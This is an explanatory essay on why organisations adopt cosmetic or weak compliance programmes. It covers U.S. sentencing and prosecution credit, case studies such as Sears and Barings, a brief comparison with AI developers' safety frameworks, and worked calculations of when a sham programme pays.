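# Why organisations adopt weak compliance programmes and how oversight can be designed against them

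## What a compliance programme is and how the law rewards having one

A compliance programme is the set of codes, training courses, monitoring, reporting channels and responsible officers that an organisation uses to try to keep its people within the law and its own rules. Most large American companies have one. Surveys from the 1990s, cited in Kimberly Krawiec's *Organizational Misconduct* (2005), found a written code of conduct at more than ninety per cent of Fortune 500 companies and more than three-quarters of other large ones. Miriam Baer's *Reframing Compliance for a Polarized World* (2025) cites market reports that value the market for compliance training at nearly $5 billion and the market for all compliance services at more than $30 billion.

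A company can have all of this, and satisfy an inspector who only checks that each part exists, while it goes on breaking the law. Suppose a maker of hospital scanners has a code that forbids bribery, a telephone hotline for reporting it, and an online course that every employee finishes each January. Its sales managers still pay hospital purchasing officials for contracts, as they did before the code existed, and the company counts on those contracts when it sets sales targets. Hotline reports go to a regional director whose bonus depends on the same contracts, and staff can retake the course's final quiz until they pass.

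Such a programme is cosmetic, meaning that it has the visible parts but does not reduce misconduct. Other writers call it a symbolic, paper or window-dressing programme. Weak programmes are a wider class that also includes those that lack money, lack power or have never been tested, whether or not anyone intended the weakness. In the United States, judges, prosecutors and regulators give companies credit for their compliance programmes, so they have to tell a working programme from one like the scanner company's.

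### The parts of a programme

Compliance programmes resemble one another because companies build them from the same two legal sources, which Krawiec identifies as the federal sentencing rules described below and the law on discrimination at work. The main element is a written code that sets out what employees may not do and, usually, how the company will investigate and punish breaches. The company uses training sessions, manuals and newsletters to explain the code to employees who would not otherwise read it. It also monitors and audits its operations to find violations that nobody has reported, for instance by sampling expense claims or payments to sales agents. Employees can use a reporting channel to pass on information that managers lack, but the channel is of little use if callers have reason to fear retaliation. A senior officer is responsible for the whole programme, so that the board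 has someone to question.

Two other legal scholars, Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, sort these measures by how they work, and Krawiec uses their terms. Policing measures, such as audits and hotlines, raise the chance that someone will discover misconduct. Preventive measures, such as pay and promotion rules and strict controls over cash, change what a person gains or risks by misconduct without affecting the chance of discovery. The difference matters to the company because an audit that finds bribes creates evidence that a prosecutor may later demand, while a rule requiring at least two people to make any cash payment does not.

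### Misconduct for the organisation and misconduct against it

Organisational misconduct is wrongdoing that people commit at least partly to benefit the organisation, such as the scanner company's bribes, which bring in contracts. Occupational misconduct benefits only the wrongdoer, often at the organisation's expense, as when a purchasing manager at the same company takes kickbacks from a supplier and overpays for parts. Krawiec applies the term "organisational misconduct" to charities and government bodies as well as companies, and to breaches of an organisation's own code that break no law.

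Much thinking about compliance rests on the principal-agent model, in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. In a company, the owners and senior managers are the principals and the employees are their agents. The agents have their own interests, and the principals cannot watch them all the time. Under this model, misconduct is an employee doing wrong against the wishes of those above. That fits the kickbacks well but may not fit the bribes, from which the owners profit, and Krawiec's article starts from that doubt. She argues that if lawmakers treat all misconduct as a principal-agent problem, giving principals a reason to police their agents looks sensible, and a compliance programme is the obvious way to do it.

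### Three rules of liability

An organisation acts only through people, so the law needs a rule for when the organisation is liable for their actions. Suppose the scanner company's bribes would ordinarily bring a $20 million fine.

Under strict vicarious liability, a company is liable for its agents' wrongdoing however much care it took to prevent it. If the penalty for a bribe is $20 million, the company pays that amount whether it had the best compliance programme in the industry or none at all. A programme still helps the company, but only by making bribes less frequent.

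Under negligence-based liability, the company is liable only if it failed to take due care. It pays nothing if the judge finds its compliance programme adequate, and the $20 million otherwise.

Composite liability combines the two. The company is always liable, but the penalty depends on the care it took. For example, a court might convict the company and fine it $8 million if its programme passes, or $20 million if it does not. Such a reduction in liability or penalty is called compliance credit.

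Under negligence-based and composite rules, but not under strict liability, someone outside the company has to judge the programme. Krawiec thinks courts cannot do this well and prefers a modified strict liability rule. Amitai Aviram disputes this position in *In Defense of Imperfect Compliance Programs* (2005).

American criminal law started with a strict rule for companies. In 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad, the Supreme Court held that a company could be guilty of a crime committed by an agent exercising the authority it had given him. Aviram notes that this rule applies even when the employee acted against company policy and instructions. The rule formally still stands, but the penalties have changed.

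### The Sentencing Guidelines

The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges use to work out sentences. Its chapter on organisations took effect on 1 November 1991. In its thirty-year review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the Commission says the chapter's major innovations were giving organisations an incentive to police themselves and guidance on how to do it. A 2005 Supreme Court ruling made the guidelines advisory, but Krawiec reports that many corporate lawyers kept telling clients to treat them as mandatory.

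In the current edition of the chapter, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the calculation starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that runs from $8,500 to $150 million according to the seriousness of the offence, the organisation's gain, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 points. The judge adds up to 5 points if senior people were involved, with more for larger organisations, and adds others for earlier offences, violating a court order and obstructing justice. The judge subtracts 3 points for an effective compliance programme. The judge also subtracts 5 if the organisation reported the offence promptly, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, or 2 if it cooperated and accepted responsibility but didn't report the offence. Each score has two multipliers,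 which the judge applies to the base fine to get the lowest and highest fine in the range.

With a base fine of $20 million, the scanner company's position would look like this:

| Situation | Score | Multipliers | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $20m to $40m |
| Effective programme, nothing else | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $8m to $16m |
| No programme, but self-report, cooperation and acceptance | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $1m to $4m |
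| Effective programme as well as self-report, cooperation and acceptance | below 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $1m to $4m |
| Senior executive took part, 5,000 or more employees | 10 | 2.00 to 4.00 | $40m to $80m |

A compliance programme by itself cuts the fine by sixty per cent. That is only part of the difference between the extremes writers often use to describe the reward, a fine of one-twentieth of the base amount and one of four times that amount. A company with no aggravating factors can reach the bottom row of multipliers by reporting itself, even without a programme, though having a programme may be the reason a company finds an offence in time to report it. The court also adds to the fine any gain from the offence that the company has not paid back, so even the smallest fine should not leave it with a profit.

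What counts as effective has become more demanding. In 2004, partly in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress had passed two years earlier after a run of accounting scandals, the Commission moved the criteria out of the commentary and into a guideline of their own. The amendment, *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004), also made them stricter. As the guideline now stands, the organisation must do at least seven things:

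1. set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior person with overall responsibility, and someone in daily charge who has adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board;
3. make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority;
4. train employees, managers and directors;
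5. monitor and audit, evaluate the programme periodically, and run a reporting channel that people can use without fear of retaliation;
6. back the programme with incentives and discipline, applied consistently;
7. respond to any crime it finds and act to prevent another.

It must also assess periodically which crimes its business makes likely, and adjust all seven to the answer.

The scanner company partly meets the first and fourth of these. It has a hotline, but the hotline reports to the wrong person, and the company fails on incentives. A judge who looked closely would refuse the credit. But judges only see a programme after it has failed to prevent an offence, and the guideline provides that this failure does not necessarily make the programme ineffective. Without such a provision, no convicted organisation could earn the credit. The judge therefore has to decide whether the offence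 happened despite a good programme or was the expected result of a poor one.

The Commission limited the credit, which an organisation generally loses if a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The organisation can still keep the credit if, among other things, the programme caught the offence before outsiders did, the company promptly reported it, and the people running the programme were not involved. Unreasonable delay in reporting also forfeits the credit. The reward is thus meant mainly for the case that the principal-agent model describes, in which employees act without their superiors' knowledge. Whether the reward is limited to that case in practice depends on how often prosecutors can show what the superiors knew.

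*Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revises the table of base fines for inflation. It is one of the Commission's latest amendments, for which *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) specifies an effective date of 1 November 2026.

Few organisations reach the stage where this calculation applies. Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, and the Sentencing Commission's statistics show that the fine guideline applied to at least 36 of them. None of those 36 received the reduction for reporting their own offences, and 15 received the one for cooperating. Courts can also order an organisation to adopt a compliance programme as part of its sentence, and they did so in 18 of the 110 cases. For most companies, the prosecutor's earlier decision about whether to bring charges matters more than sentencing.

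### What prosecutors look for

The Justice Department has told its prosecutors since at least 1999 to consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it. Krawiec points out that this turns strict liability into something close to a negligence rule, because a company that isn't charged avoids criminal liability.

The Department's current guide is its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first issued in 2017 and last updated on 23 September 2024, according to Ethisphere, a company that advises businesses on ethics programmes. Prosecutors use it at every stage of a case and are expected to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The 2024 update added the risks of artificial intelligence and other new technology, and the use of data in running a programme,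 according to *Recent Updates to the DOJ's Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Companies also use the guide as a specification, which spreads good practice but helps a company that wants only the appearance of a programme to work out what to show.

On 10 March 2026 the Department adopted a Corporate Enforcement Policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust. *DOJ's First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that a company that discloses misconduct voluntarily, cooperates and puts matters right will not face prosecution, barring limited aggravating circumstances. *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) notes that the Department still expects an effective programme suited to the company's risks and an analysis of the root cause of the misconduct. The largest reward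 therefore now depends on what a company does after it finds misconduct. A programme still helps the company find the misconduct and show that it has put matters right.

### Credit outside criminal law

Other fields quickly copied the idea, and Krawiec had listed many of them by 2005. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services reduced civil penalties for organisations with effective programmes and in some cases spared them criminal penalties. In securities law, a brokerage firm accused of failing to supervise an employee could defend itself by pointing to procedures reasonably designed to catch violations. Delaware's courts, which decide much of American company law, held in the 1996 *Caremark* case that directors could be personally liable if they made no attempt to set up a reporting system. Krawiec thought the risk was probably slight, but boards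 treated it as real.

Employment law probably went furthest in rewarding compliance programmes. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence for cases in which a supervisor harasses a subordinate without the employer's knowledge. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Many lower courts came close to treating a written policy as enough, though the Supreme Court had not said it was. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the defence for a Tennessee state agency that had an anti-harassment policy, a complaint procedure the plaintiff had not used, and a two-hour training session. According to surveys that Krawiec cites, only two to fifteen per cent of harassment victims use such procedures, and many of the rest don't because they fear retaliation or expect nobody to believe them.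 In 1999 the Supreme Court also allowed employers to avoid punitive damages for discrimination by showing good-faith efforts to comply with the law.

### The counterpart in AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models have built something similar to a compliance programme. Each developer's frontier safety framework is a published document saying how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It serves roughly the same purpose as the code in a compliance programme. Safety teams test the models, much as compliance staff monitor and audit, and internal bodies review the work. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published frameworks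 when it updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. All twelve included some provision for internal or outside oversight of whether the company carries out its own framework, but only seven said they intended to test models in a way that would not underestimate what they can do. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California now requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one.

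## Ask whether the organisation gains from the misconduct

Anyone judging a compliance programme needs to know early on whether the organisation gains from the misconduct. The scanner company loses money on its purchasing manager's kickbacks, so it has every reason to hire good auditors and want them to succeed. But it gains revenue from its sales managers' bribes. Auditors who stopped the bribes would cost it that revenue as well as their salaries, so nobody senior has much reason to ask why they find so few. When the organisation gains from the misconduct, closer monitoring of employees will achieve little until something changes what the organisation wants.

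Krawiec thinks American law largely ignores whether the organisation gains from the misconduct because it relies too heavily on the principal-agent model. She objects that senior managers shape what employees do, and that an organisation may profit from conduct its own rules forbid.

### How managers produce misconduct they never ordered

Employees learn from their superiors and colleagues which rules matter. They are more likely to break the law if they think management's commitment to it is only for show, or if their pay depends on results and nobody asks how they got them. In one survey that Krawiec cites, 98.8 per cent of managers ranked support from top management above measures such as codes and training for encouraging ethical conduct, and 93 per cent ranked corporate culture above them. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure misconduct, but managers were in a good position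 to judge what influences their employees.

Senior managers don't have to order misconduct for any of this to happen. Krawiec accepts that they rarely take part in it or know of it directly. More often they set up a system that rewards it and then avoid finding out. In 2003, for example, American authorities charged seven former employees of the financial company Prudential with fraud over mutual-fund trades they had made for hedge funds, but did not charge the company or its senior managers. The brokers claimed that their managers and the compliance department had known about the trades all along and had rewarded them handsomely for the fees.

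The link between pay and misconduct is usually hard to prove, but Krawiec gives the car-repair business of Sears, Roebuck, then the second-largest retailer in the United States, as a case where it is quite clear. The Los Angeles Times' *State to Seek to Lift Auto Repair License of Sears* (1992) reported that Sears had cut its repair staff's hourly wages, begun paying them commissions, and set quotas. Investigators said that managers at one store gave employees a daily target of two tyres, five front-end alignments, and eight sets each of shock absorbers and springs. Employees who fell short risked bad shifts, a transfer to lower-paid work, or dismissal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips*, employees also described sales contests, with baseball tickets for winning staff and a trip to the Indianapolis 500 motor race for managers of the top-selling departments.

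Complaints about Sears rose by half over three years, and California's Department of Consumer Affairs sent undercover agents to its repair centres. Most of the agents' cars had worn brake pads and nothing else wrong. The department said Sears sold the agents unnecessary repairs in 35 of 38 tests, at an average overcharge of $223, and in one case replaced springs that had done 18 miles. In New Jersey, all six Sears centres that state inspectors visited recommended unnecessary repairs, according to The Holmes Report's *Can Reputation Management Render Crisis Management Redundant* (1992).

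A few dishonest mechanics could not have produced results like these. Sears had the means to monitor its staff, but it monitored sales rather than misconduct. One long-serving employee said that the company tracked each person's sales every week.

Sears denied wrongdoing. It said that commissions were normal in the industry, which pay consultants confirmed, and that the supposed quotas were only sales goals. The Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992) reported that Sears settled in September 1992 by offering up to $46.6 million in coupons to customers nationwide and refunds to Californians, and by accepting three years' probation in the state. By then it had dropped the quotas and conceded that its incentives had "created an environment in which mistakes did occur".

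Sears's daily quotas for particular parts may have done more of the damage than commission, since a mechanic cannot control how many cars arrive with broken springs. The Los Angeles Times' *Companies Rethink Sales Incentives in Wake of Sears Case* (1992) describes a competitor, Pep Boys, that had put its mechanics on commission a few months earlier. Pep Boys made them sign a code of ethics, gave employees a phone line for reporting sales abuse, and paid no commission for redoing a repair. It reported that complaints about botched repairs fell considerably. This is one company's account of a few months, but it suggests that commission alone may not have caused the misconduct at Sears.

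The effect of Sears's pay changes is also unclear. Sears ended commissions for mechanics and cut those of salespeople to one per cent, and the official who had led the investigation later said he could find no consistent problems. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sears Will Get Back Into the Lube Business in Just a Jiffy* also reports that Sears had restructured the business around tyres and batteries, which left its staff fewer chances to sell an unneeded repair. The allegations also continued. In 2004, Sears agreed to pay more than $625,000 over claims that it had charged for four-wheel alignments on cars whose rear wheels did not adjust, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. AG, Sears Roebuck Drive Forward on Settlement Deal* (2004).

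### Three cases where the organisation looks like the victim

Sears plainly took in money from the repairs. Krawiec's second objection is harder to establish, because it concerns conduct that seems only to hurt the organisation. She says the research is too preliminary to conclude that such conduct raises profits, but she wants readers to be more sceptical when a company blames a few deviant employees.

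A rogue trader makes unauthorised trades, often with an employer's money. Banks limit the risk a trader may take and the losses they may run up, and rogue traders break one or both limits. Toshihide Iguchi of Daiwa Bank lost $50,000 on a trade in 1983 and hid it. Over the next twelve years he made about 30,000 unauthorised trades trying to win the money back, and the loss grew to $1.1 billion.

It is hard to see what Daiwa gained, but Krawiec (2000) argues in *Accounting for Greed* that banks gain from the conditions that produce such traders. Banks typically pay a bonus of ten to twelve per cent of a trader's net profits, so a trader gets a share of a winning bet and loses at most a bonus and a job on a losing one. Trading floors also attract people who like risk and teach them to look after their own accounts. These habits make traders profitable, so managers accept an occasional disaster.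 A bank that tries to change these incentives can lose valuable staff. After large trading losses in 1994, Salomon Brothers decided to pay traders and other staff up to half their income in shares that they could not sell for five years. Twenty of its 200 managing directors left, including several top traders, and Salomon dropped the plan.

Srilata Zaheer's comparison of currency-trading rooms in the United States and Japan gives the argument some support. The American firms tended towards what she calls market control, with wide authority, few limits and high bonuses. The Japanese firms tended towards bureaucratic control, with little discretion, strict limits and low bonuses. Krawiec reports that the market-control firms were significantly more profitable and considered higher levels of risk acceptable, but did not take significantly more risk. Zaheer (1997), in *Acceptable Risk*, also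 found that the level of risk a trading room considered acceptable influenced how much it took, while national culture did not. It is therefore more useful to compare the two ways of running a trading room than the two countries.

Krawiec acknowledges that Zaheer did not measure how often traders broke the rules. She adds that rogue traders hide their trades from the formal controls, so the study may have missed them. Krawiec therefore has evidence that organisations gain from loose control, but not that it leads to rogue trading. In her 2000 article, she calls her ideas preliminary and asks for an empirical test.

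**Discrimination.** An employer might find a homogeneous team cheaper to run, and so gain from discrimination. Companies often say that a diverse workforce is good for business, which would give them a reason to stop managers who discriminate, but Krawiec found the research less clear. Teams whose members differ in education or technical skill sometimes find more creative solutions. Differences of race, age and gender had mixed effects on a team's results, and generally came with higher turnover, poorer communication, and more absence among the members who differed from the rest. Donald Langevoort, a law professor, theorises that contests for promotion between middle managers favour people who can form close alliances and drop them when it suits, which is easier for someone who resembles the majority.

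Textile mills in the American South once openly refused to hire Black workers so that white workers would feel privileged, and then used that feeling to justify low wages and unsafe conditions.

This is the weakest of the three cases. The researchers studied the performance of work groups rather than the profits of firms that discriminate. The friction they found may also come partly from how the majority treats newcomers, which managers can influence. Frances Milliken and Luis Martins, who reviewed the research, thought that organisations would drive out people who differ from the majority unless someone managed this tendency. Krawiec's argument explains how executives could see little reason to examine who gets promoted even if none of them were prejudiced. She does not claim that they exclude people on purpose to improve teamwork.

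**Financial fraud.** False accounts hurt shareholders when managers use them to hide a failing division that the owners would otherwise sell. They can also bring money into the firm. In 1994 the investment bank Kidder Peabody reportedly discovered that Joseph Jett, its chief government bond trader, had credited himself with $350 million in fictitious profits, while his real trades lost $100 million. He had received a $9 million bonus for 1993. On those facts, Kidder was his victim. Jett contended that its managers knew about and encouraged the trades because the apparent profits helped Kidder get a large, badly needed loan. Krawiec's only source for this is Jett's contention, so the case illustrates how a firm might gain from false profits but doesn't establish that Kidder did.

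The energy company Enron kept false accounts, allegedly in part because accurate ones would have lowered its credit rating and damaged its derivatives trading. It also reportedly smoothed its trading profits to look less risky and raise its share price. Whether shareholders gained depends on when they sold. Krawiec notes that investors who own shares in many companies do better overall when accounts are accurate, even if false accounts temporarily raise one company's share price.

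### Gain or ignorance

A company that tolerates misconduct can look the same from outside as one that has failed to notice it. An organisation can stay ignorant for a long time even when it gains nothing from doing so, as Daiwa did. Krawiec gives a second explanation for rogue trading, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. People who have made a decision tend to put more into it when it goes badly. In experiments by B. M. Staw, subjects gave more money to a losing division of a company if they had originally chosen to fund it than if they believed another executive had. Managers who recruited a star trader may ignore warnings about him for the same reason. This explanation casts some doubt on Krawiec's bolder claim that managers consciously decide to tolerate some rogue trading, because it doesn't require them to have made any such decision.

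Carelessness explains the misconduct at Sears almost as well as greed does. An article in Harvard Business Review treats the case as an example of ill-conceived goals. Managers often reward sales when they want profit, and their own biases keep them from seeing the effects of their incentives.

How managers respond to a warning is better evidence than what they say they knew before it. California told Sears about its investigation in January 1992. Employees later said managers had told them to soften their sales talk. In March the state sent in ten more cars, and seven received unnecessary repairs, although the average overcharge had fallen to $100. Sears eliminated the quotas only after the scandal became public. Managers' ignorance cannot explain the overselling after January, though some of it might have continued because large companies change slowly.

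It also helps to look at whom the organisation rewarded. In the same year, the telephone company GTE suspended 20 employees for allegedly selling customers services they did not want. One of them had won a trip, a $500 bonus and the company's "President's Quality Award" the year before, and had trained other staff in his methods. GTE was not convinced that its incentives were to blame. But managers who present an employee as a model for others have at least seen that employee's results and approved of them.

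The gain may also be smaller than it looks. *The Hidden Costs of Organizational Dishonesty*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that organisations that deceive customers or suppliers suffer surprisingly costly internal damage. Sears's losses were more visible. Its settlement covered 933,000 purchases of the parts in question over eighteen months. If one in five of those purchases was unnecessary and cost the customer $223, Sears would have taken in about $42 million from them. Lost sales, which Sears itself estimated at $700,000 a day, would have wiped that out in two months. But managers set quotas before they know whether anyone will find out, so the gain they expect shapes their behaviour, and they may have good reason to expect a profit even if the company later regrets the misconduct.

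### Whether the principal-agent model can absorb the point

A defender of the principal-agent model could reply that all of this is consistent with the model. Jonathan Macey, another legal scholar, argued in 1991 that even when employees break the law to raise the company's profits, they do it mainly to protect or advance their own careers. Krawiec answers that such misconduct helps a career only by making the company look more profitable, so unless employees systematically misjudge its effects, it must produce real or apparent profits. Real profits that exceed the real costs always benefit shareholders, and apparent profits sometimes do.

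Her answer only partly resolves the problem. A Sears mechanic needed the sale to count towards his quota that day, whether or not the company would be better off in two years. Apparent profits are enough for the employee but, as she concedes, they only sometimes benefit shareholders.

A defender of the principal-agent model could also drop the assumption that principals want their agents to obey the law. Shareholders would then be principals who want the bribes paid, and managers would be faithful agents who design pay to encourage bribery. The model would survive, because what economists know about contracts and monitoring would still apply. But the usual remedy would no longer follow, because giving these principals better control over their employees would help them get more bribery. Krawiec is therefore disputing an assumption about what owners want rather than the model itself, and a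 good principal-agent theorist can accept her correction.

The assumption is common in practical advice. *The Trouble With Corporate Compliance Programs*, also in MIT Sloan Management Review, notes that Volkswagen's programme did not stop employees from installing software to cheat emissions tests. It recommends that companies learn more about how individual employees make ethical decisions. If the software helped Volkswagen sell cars, that advice would not remove the motive for installing it.

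Dropping the assumption also means asking whose interests conflict. If owners and managers both gain, the conflict is between the company and everyone else, and only outside pressure will change the company's behaviour. If senior managers gain now and the owners lose later, as may have happened at Sears, a board that looks further ahead has a reason to act on its own. That reason is weaker if share-based pay makes the managers think like short-term owners.

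### Placing a case

An overseer can classify most kinds of misconduct by asking five questions. The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, is a useful test because the answers conflict. Krawiec reports that Nick Leeson, a trader in the bank's Singapore office, lost $1.4 billion on futures contracts and hid the losses, and that the bank declared bankruptcy in February 1995.

1. *Before anyone finds out, does the organisation have more money or less?* Barings had less. The exchange demanded larger deposits as Leeson's positions lost value, and the bank sent S$1.7 billion to Singapore to cover them.
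2. *Does the misconduct help anyone above the wrongdoer?* It probably did for as long as the losses stayed hidden. Leeson was a star who earned large bonuses, and when a trader appears to make money, his superiors usually look good and earn more too. He said of Barings' senior managers that "they wanted to believe".
3. *What would the organisation give up by stopping it?* Very little. Barings let Leeson settle his own trades, which the industry already regarded as improper because it makes losses easier to hide. Giving that job to someone else would not have made any honest trader less profitable.
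4. *What did managers do with the warnings they had?* They kept sending money. Rival firms had begun to notice the size of Leeson's positions before most people at Barings became suspicious. A Price Waterhouse report for Singapore's finance minister concluded that if the managers' claims of ignorance were true, key people had been grossly negligent or wilfully blind.
5. *Does the same thing happen wherever the same pay and targets apply?* The known losses came from one trader in one office. At Sears they came from nearly every centre that the agents tested.

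Barings resembles the case of the purchasing manager's kickbacks in the first, third and fifth answers. Its owners were losing money and would have wanted the trading stopped, and an ordinary control could have exposed it cheaply. The third answer also counts against Krawiec's claim that preventing rogue trading is extraordinarily expensive, at least in this case. The second and fourth answers affect who should run the control. Leeson's superiors had reasons to like the profits he reported, so the person settling his trades needed to report to someone whose pay and reputation did not depend on those profits.

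## Calculate when a weak programme is the cheapest choice

A company that gains from misconduct may still want to stop it, because the fines can exceed the gain. But if courts give credit for compliance programmes and cannot tell a good programme from a cosmetic one, the company can get a lower fine while still profiting from the misconduct. How attractive this is depends on a few quantities, such as the size of the gain and the chance of detection, and a simple calculation shows which matter most.

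### Why cosmetic programmes pass inspection

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that companies can easily copy the signs of an effective programme, while courts and regulators struggle to find out whether it works. Any company can buy a code, a hotline and training records, but outsiders cannot easily see whether anyone investigates the hotline reports. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman expect judges to assess equipment more reliably than effort. A judge can establish that a securities firm records its brokers' telephone calls, but not so easily how carefully its staff look for fraud. Pay is also hard to judge, because a bonus plan that rewards good work is likely to reward profitable misconduct too.

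Judges also have to work back from a failure, and they can infer little from a single bribe about how many others the programme prevented. Krawiec adds that a court can misjudge both what a company should have done and whether it did so. She accepts that someone with enough time and money could judge a programme reliably, but points out that society has shown no willingness to give courts, prosecutors and agencies those resources.

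Some courts require little of employers in harassment cases. In a 1999 case that Krawiec cites, a federal appeals court held that an employer's policy counted strongly in its favour unless there was evidence that the employer had adopted it in bad faith or that it did not work. Most such evidence would be in the employer's own files. In 2000 another appeals court held that an employer with a general anti-discrimination policy, but no specific policy against sexual harassment, could never show that it had taken reasonable care. Together, the rulings give employers a strong reason to adopt a policy but little reason to do more.

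### A worked example

In this invented example, misconduct by a firm's employees earns the firm 10. The authorities detect it with probability 0.2 and then fine the firm 100. The amounts could be in millions of dollars, and they are averages for each case of misconduct that would occur if the firm had no programme.

The firm can have no programme, spend 0.5 on a cosmetic one, or spend 2 on an effective one. The cosmetic programme affects neither the number of cases nor the chance of detection. The effective programme prevents nine cases in ten and, because it uncovers evidence, raises the chance of detecting the remaining case to 0.5. The firm cares only about its average profit. Under a rule with credit, the court cuts the fine by 60 per cent for any programme, which is the reduction the Sentencing Guidelines give for an effective one.

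| | No programme | Cosmetic | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from misconduct | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of the programme | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected fine without credit | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| **Result without credit** | **−10** | **−10.5** | **−6** |
| Expected fine with credit | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| **Result with credit** | **−10** | **+1.5** | **−3** |

Without credit, the effective programme is the cheapest choice and the cosmetic one wastes 0.5. Credit makes the cosmetic programme the cheapest by 4.5. Spending 0.5 on it cuts the firm's expected fine by 12, so the firm now makes money from misconduct that used to cost it 10.

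Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, compared buying compliance to buying insurance. A company buys just enough compliance to shift liability away from itself and then has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

The price of the effective programme has little effect on the result. Even a free programme that prevented all misconduct would leave the firm at zero, which is worse than the +1.5 from the cosmetic programme. The cosmetic programme comes out ahead mainly because the reduced fine, which averages 8, no longer exceeds the gain of 10. In the next table, one number changes at a time and any programme still earns the credit.

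| Quantity | In the example | Value at which the effective programme wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from misconduct | 10 | below 5 |
| Chance of detection without an effective programme | 0.2 | above 0.3125 |
| Reduction in the fine | 60% | below 30% |
| Fine before the reduction | 100 | above 175 |
| Cost of the effective programme | 2 | none, even if free |
| Share of misconduct it prevents | 90% | none, even at 100% |

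The size of the gain from misconduct matters most in deciding which firms need supervision. A firm that gained nothing but still faced the fine would lose 8.5 with the cosmetic programme and 4 with the effective one, so it would buy the effective one unsupervised. Krawiec's argument about credit therefore depends on her other argument, that organisations often profit from misconduct.

The ranking stays the same if the authorities take back the gain from firms they catch, as the Guidelines require. The cosmetic programme then yields −0.5 and the effective one −3.5. Higher fines can change the ranking, but in the example the fine would have to rise by more than three-quarters. Aviram suggests in a footnote that if reduced fines deter too little, the government can raise the maximum sentence and keep the reduction.

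The example also treats the firm as one person. Krawiec's second reason for choosing an ineffective programme is that managers may enjoy the benefits of misconduct and suffer few of the losses. If the managers count all of the gain but only half of the fine, then without any credit they would put the result at 0 with no programme and −3.5 with the effective one. They would reject the effective programme whether or not the law rewarded cosmetic ones.

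### How often the court has to be right

Suppose the court no longer accepts every programme, but recognises some cosmetic ones and refuses them the credit. Each refusal adds 60 to the fine. Since the authorities detect one case in five, the firm would pay an average of 12 more per case if the court recognised every cosmetic programme, and 3 more if it recognised a quarter of them. The court has to recognise more than 37.5 per cent of them to bring the cosmetic programme from +1.5 to below the effective programme's −3.

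That low rate is enough only if the court never refuses credit to an effective programme. If it refuses credit to one effective programme in five, it has to recognise 42.5 per cent of the cosmetic ones. A court that decided every case by tossing a coin would leave the firm at −4.5 with either kind of programme, so the firm would have no reason to prefer the effective one.

A larger reward also requires prosecutors to judge programmes more accurately. If the prosecutor lets a firm off entirely because of its programme, the cosmetic programme yields 9.5 and the effective one −1. Prosecutors would then have to recognise more than 52.5 per cent of cosmetic programmes. In either case, the firm responds to the chance of recognition that its managers expect when they buy the programme. Managers who think their imitation is better than most will expect a lower chance.

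### Arlen's perverse effect

Abolishing the credit would be the simplest response, since the effective programme was the cheapest choice without it, but that result depended partly on the programme preventing 90 per cent of misconduct. Arlen (1994) pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a company that looks for misconduct finds evidence against itself, and under strict liability it has to pay for what it finds. This is a problem for programmes that prevent less misconduct.

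Arlen and Kraakman argue that monitoring affects a company's expected fines in two opposite ways. It lowers them by deterring some employees from misconduct, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn of the misconduct that still occurs. The authorities can subpoena the company's records, which the company cannot withhold by claiming a right against self-incrimination. Employees may also report what the monitoring reveals, sometimes for a reward. When the government investigated the securities firm Princeton Newport, it used the firm's own trading records and its recordings of traders' telephone calls.

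In Arlen and Kraakman's illustration, a firm that does not monitor has five cases of misconduct, each with a one in five chance of detection, so it can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors, it has three cases, each with a one in two chance of detection, so it can expect to pay one and a half fines. The firm will therefore not monitor, and raising the fine gives it even more reason not to.

The worked example has the same rise in detection, from 0.2 to 0.5. If the firm gets no credit for its programme, each case of misconduct that the effective programme fails to prevent costs the firm 40, which is the expected fine of 50 less the gain of 10. If the programme prevents 80 per cent of misconduct, the remaining 20 per cent costs 8 and the programme itself costs 2. The total equals the loss of 10 from having no programme, so the programme is worth buying only if it prevents more than 80 per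 cent. A programme that prevents 70 per cent is worth buying only if the fine is above 180, and one that prevents 60 per cent or less is not worth buying however high the fine is.

That threshold is high mostly because the programme makes detection more likely. If the programme left the chance of detection at 0.2, it would pay for itself by preventing more than 20 per cent of offences. A company under strict liability therefore has a reason to favour preventive measures, such as controls over cash, and to avoid audits.

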